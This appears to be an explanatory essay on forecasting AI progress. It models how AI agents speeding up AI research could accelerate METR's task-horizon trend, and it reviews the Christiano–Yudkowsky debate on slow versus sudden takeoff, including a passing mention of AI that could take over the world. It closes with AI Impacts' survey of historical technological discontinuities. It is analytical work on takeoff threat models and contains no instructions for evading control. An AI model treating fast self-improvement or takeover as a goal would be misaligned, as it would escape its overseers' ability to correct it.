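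The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. That is 9% per point over the 16 points, or a G of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the return per point is rising.

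The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Their calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. With research effort still growing threefold a year, G would be:

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

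The bottom-right value is above the threshold, but it may be too high. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would mean a lower return on each unit of effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

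A faster pace at one company doesn't show that feedback has passed the threshold. In the simplified example, a G of 0.47 is enough to make progress 1.9 times as fast, the speedup METR estimated at Anthropic. The pace would settle at that speed if G then stayed the same, but it would keep increasing if G kept rising as models improved.

Feedback also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. The five rounds in the table take 15 months if each round takes three months, and five years if each takes a year. The delay can make feedback arrive in steps. Willison (2026) describes a chart of OpenAI's daily spending per researcher on coding agents, which reached about $150 in June, stayed flat into July, and rose to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to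 the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

### What each cause predicts for the next models

The table shows how many times longer the record horizon would become, starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months. The S-curve row starts six months after the peak of a burst. In the feedback row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Cause | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
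|---|---|---|---|
| Many small improvements | 3.2× | 10× | 100× |
| Reinforcement learning fades and seven-month doublings return | 1.8× | 3.3× | 11× |
| S-curves two years apart | 1.6× | 2.5× | 100× |
| Feedback keeps strengthening | 3.3× | 14× | 1,400× |

A year of data should be enough to distinguish steady growth from a slowdown, since the first two rows differ by 1.6 doublings by then. It probably wouldn't show whether the slowdown was permanent or a plateau before the next burst. Steady growth and strengthening feedback are also hard to distinguish for a year, but differ by almost four doublings after two years.

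A one-time gain from a new method or a larger model would raise task horizons without changing how fast they grow afterward. Reasoning models also raised the growth rate, which stayed well above the old pace after o1. AI agents were still too weak at research to be the main cause of a faster trend that began around 2024. Agents speeding up AI research are a more plausible cause of the acceleration at Anthropic since late 2025.

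### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

People argued about whether AI progress would be sudden long before METR drew its chart. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the case for gradual progress to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected the first advanced AIs to be uploaded human brains. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revised and extended Hanson's arguments in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the change would be abrupt.

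Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected one because a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. If it were worth spending a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone would already have spent half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that could still transform it.

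Human evolution seems to be a counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours, but no science or industry. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies try to make each AI system as useful as possible. A trait can change abruptly when nobody is trying to improve it, but progress should be smoother when many people are.

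Yudkowsky argued that the effects of an invention need not be continuous, though he agreed that one can always find something continuous in its history. For example, no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He thought human evolution shows that a small change in design can open up many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

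He also objected to Christiano's claim that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. In a nuclear reactor, the difference between each neutron producing an average of 0.999 new ones and 1.001 is small. But after 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would dwindle to about 45 at the lower rate and grow to about 22 billion at the higher one.

A feedback strength of 1 is the same kind of threshold, but the comparison doesn't show how quickly AI would cross it or how long each round of improvement would take. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second. If a round of AI improvement takes months and feedback strengthens gradually, horizons would curve upward over several model releases. If AI could improve itself within days, a single release might contain many rounds of progress.

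Smooth growth in time horizons fits Christiano's view, since developers work hard on the kinds of tasks METR uses. It is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expected measures such as world output to stay on trend until shortly before an abrupt change. Both were mainly concerned with systems much more capable than today's, and Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

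### How often other technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures a discontinuity by how many years early a development arrived compared with the previous trend. For example, if a record of 600 units had been rising by two units a year and reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, or a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers counted discontinuities of at least ten years. They called a discontinuity "large" if it was at least 100 years and "robust" if it clearly broke from a well-defined trend.

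| | All | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events responsible | 63 | 29 | 10 |

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these counts are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. The two AI trends in the survey had no discontinuities. Chess programs were at most about four years ahead of trend, and AlexNet, the 2012 system that made neural networks dominant in image recognition, was a few years ahead.

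Some of the jumps came from gradual progress crossing a threshold. Airplanes became faster year by year, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. They could do that by 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. A hacking test that counts only completed attacks can produce a jump in the same way.

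No release on METR's chart comes close to a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump of ten years' progress ahead of trend. With a seven-month doubling time, ten years is 17 doublings, so o1 would have needed a horizon of about 12 working years. Its horizon was about 40 minutes, which put it about 14 months ahead of the seven-month trend, or four to six years ahead of the trend from the slow year before it. The standard is demanding for a field that moves this fast, and a jump too small to meet it can still make a forecast for the next model badly wrong.

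Grace also found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the survey's 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Progress sometimes sped up after a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Sometimes progress stalled instead. After the Egyptians built the tallest pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

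Grace suggests that a discontinuity makes further fast progress more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link may come from the method, because when a trend suddenly steepens, its first new record already looks like a jump compared with the old rate. The 14 out of 15 figure also isn't the share of jumps that lead to faster growth. Twenty trends had a discontinuity, so at most 70% of those trends also had a change of pace at the same time. The share was probably lower for individual jumps, since many trends had several.
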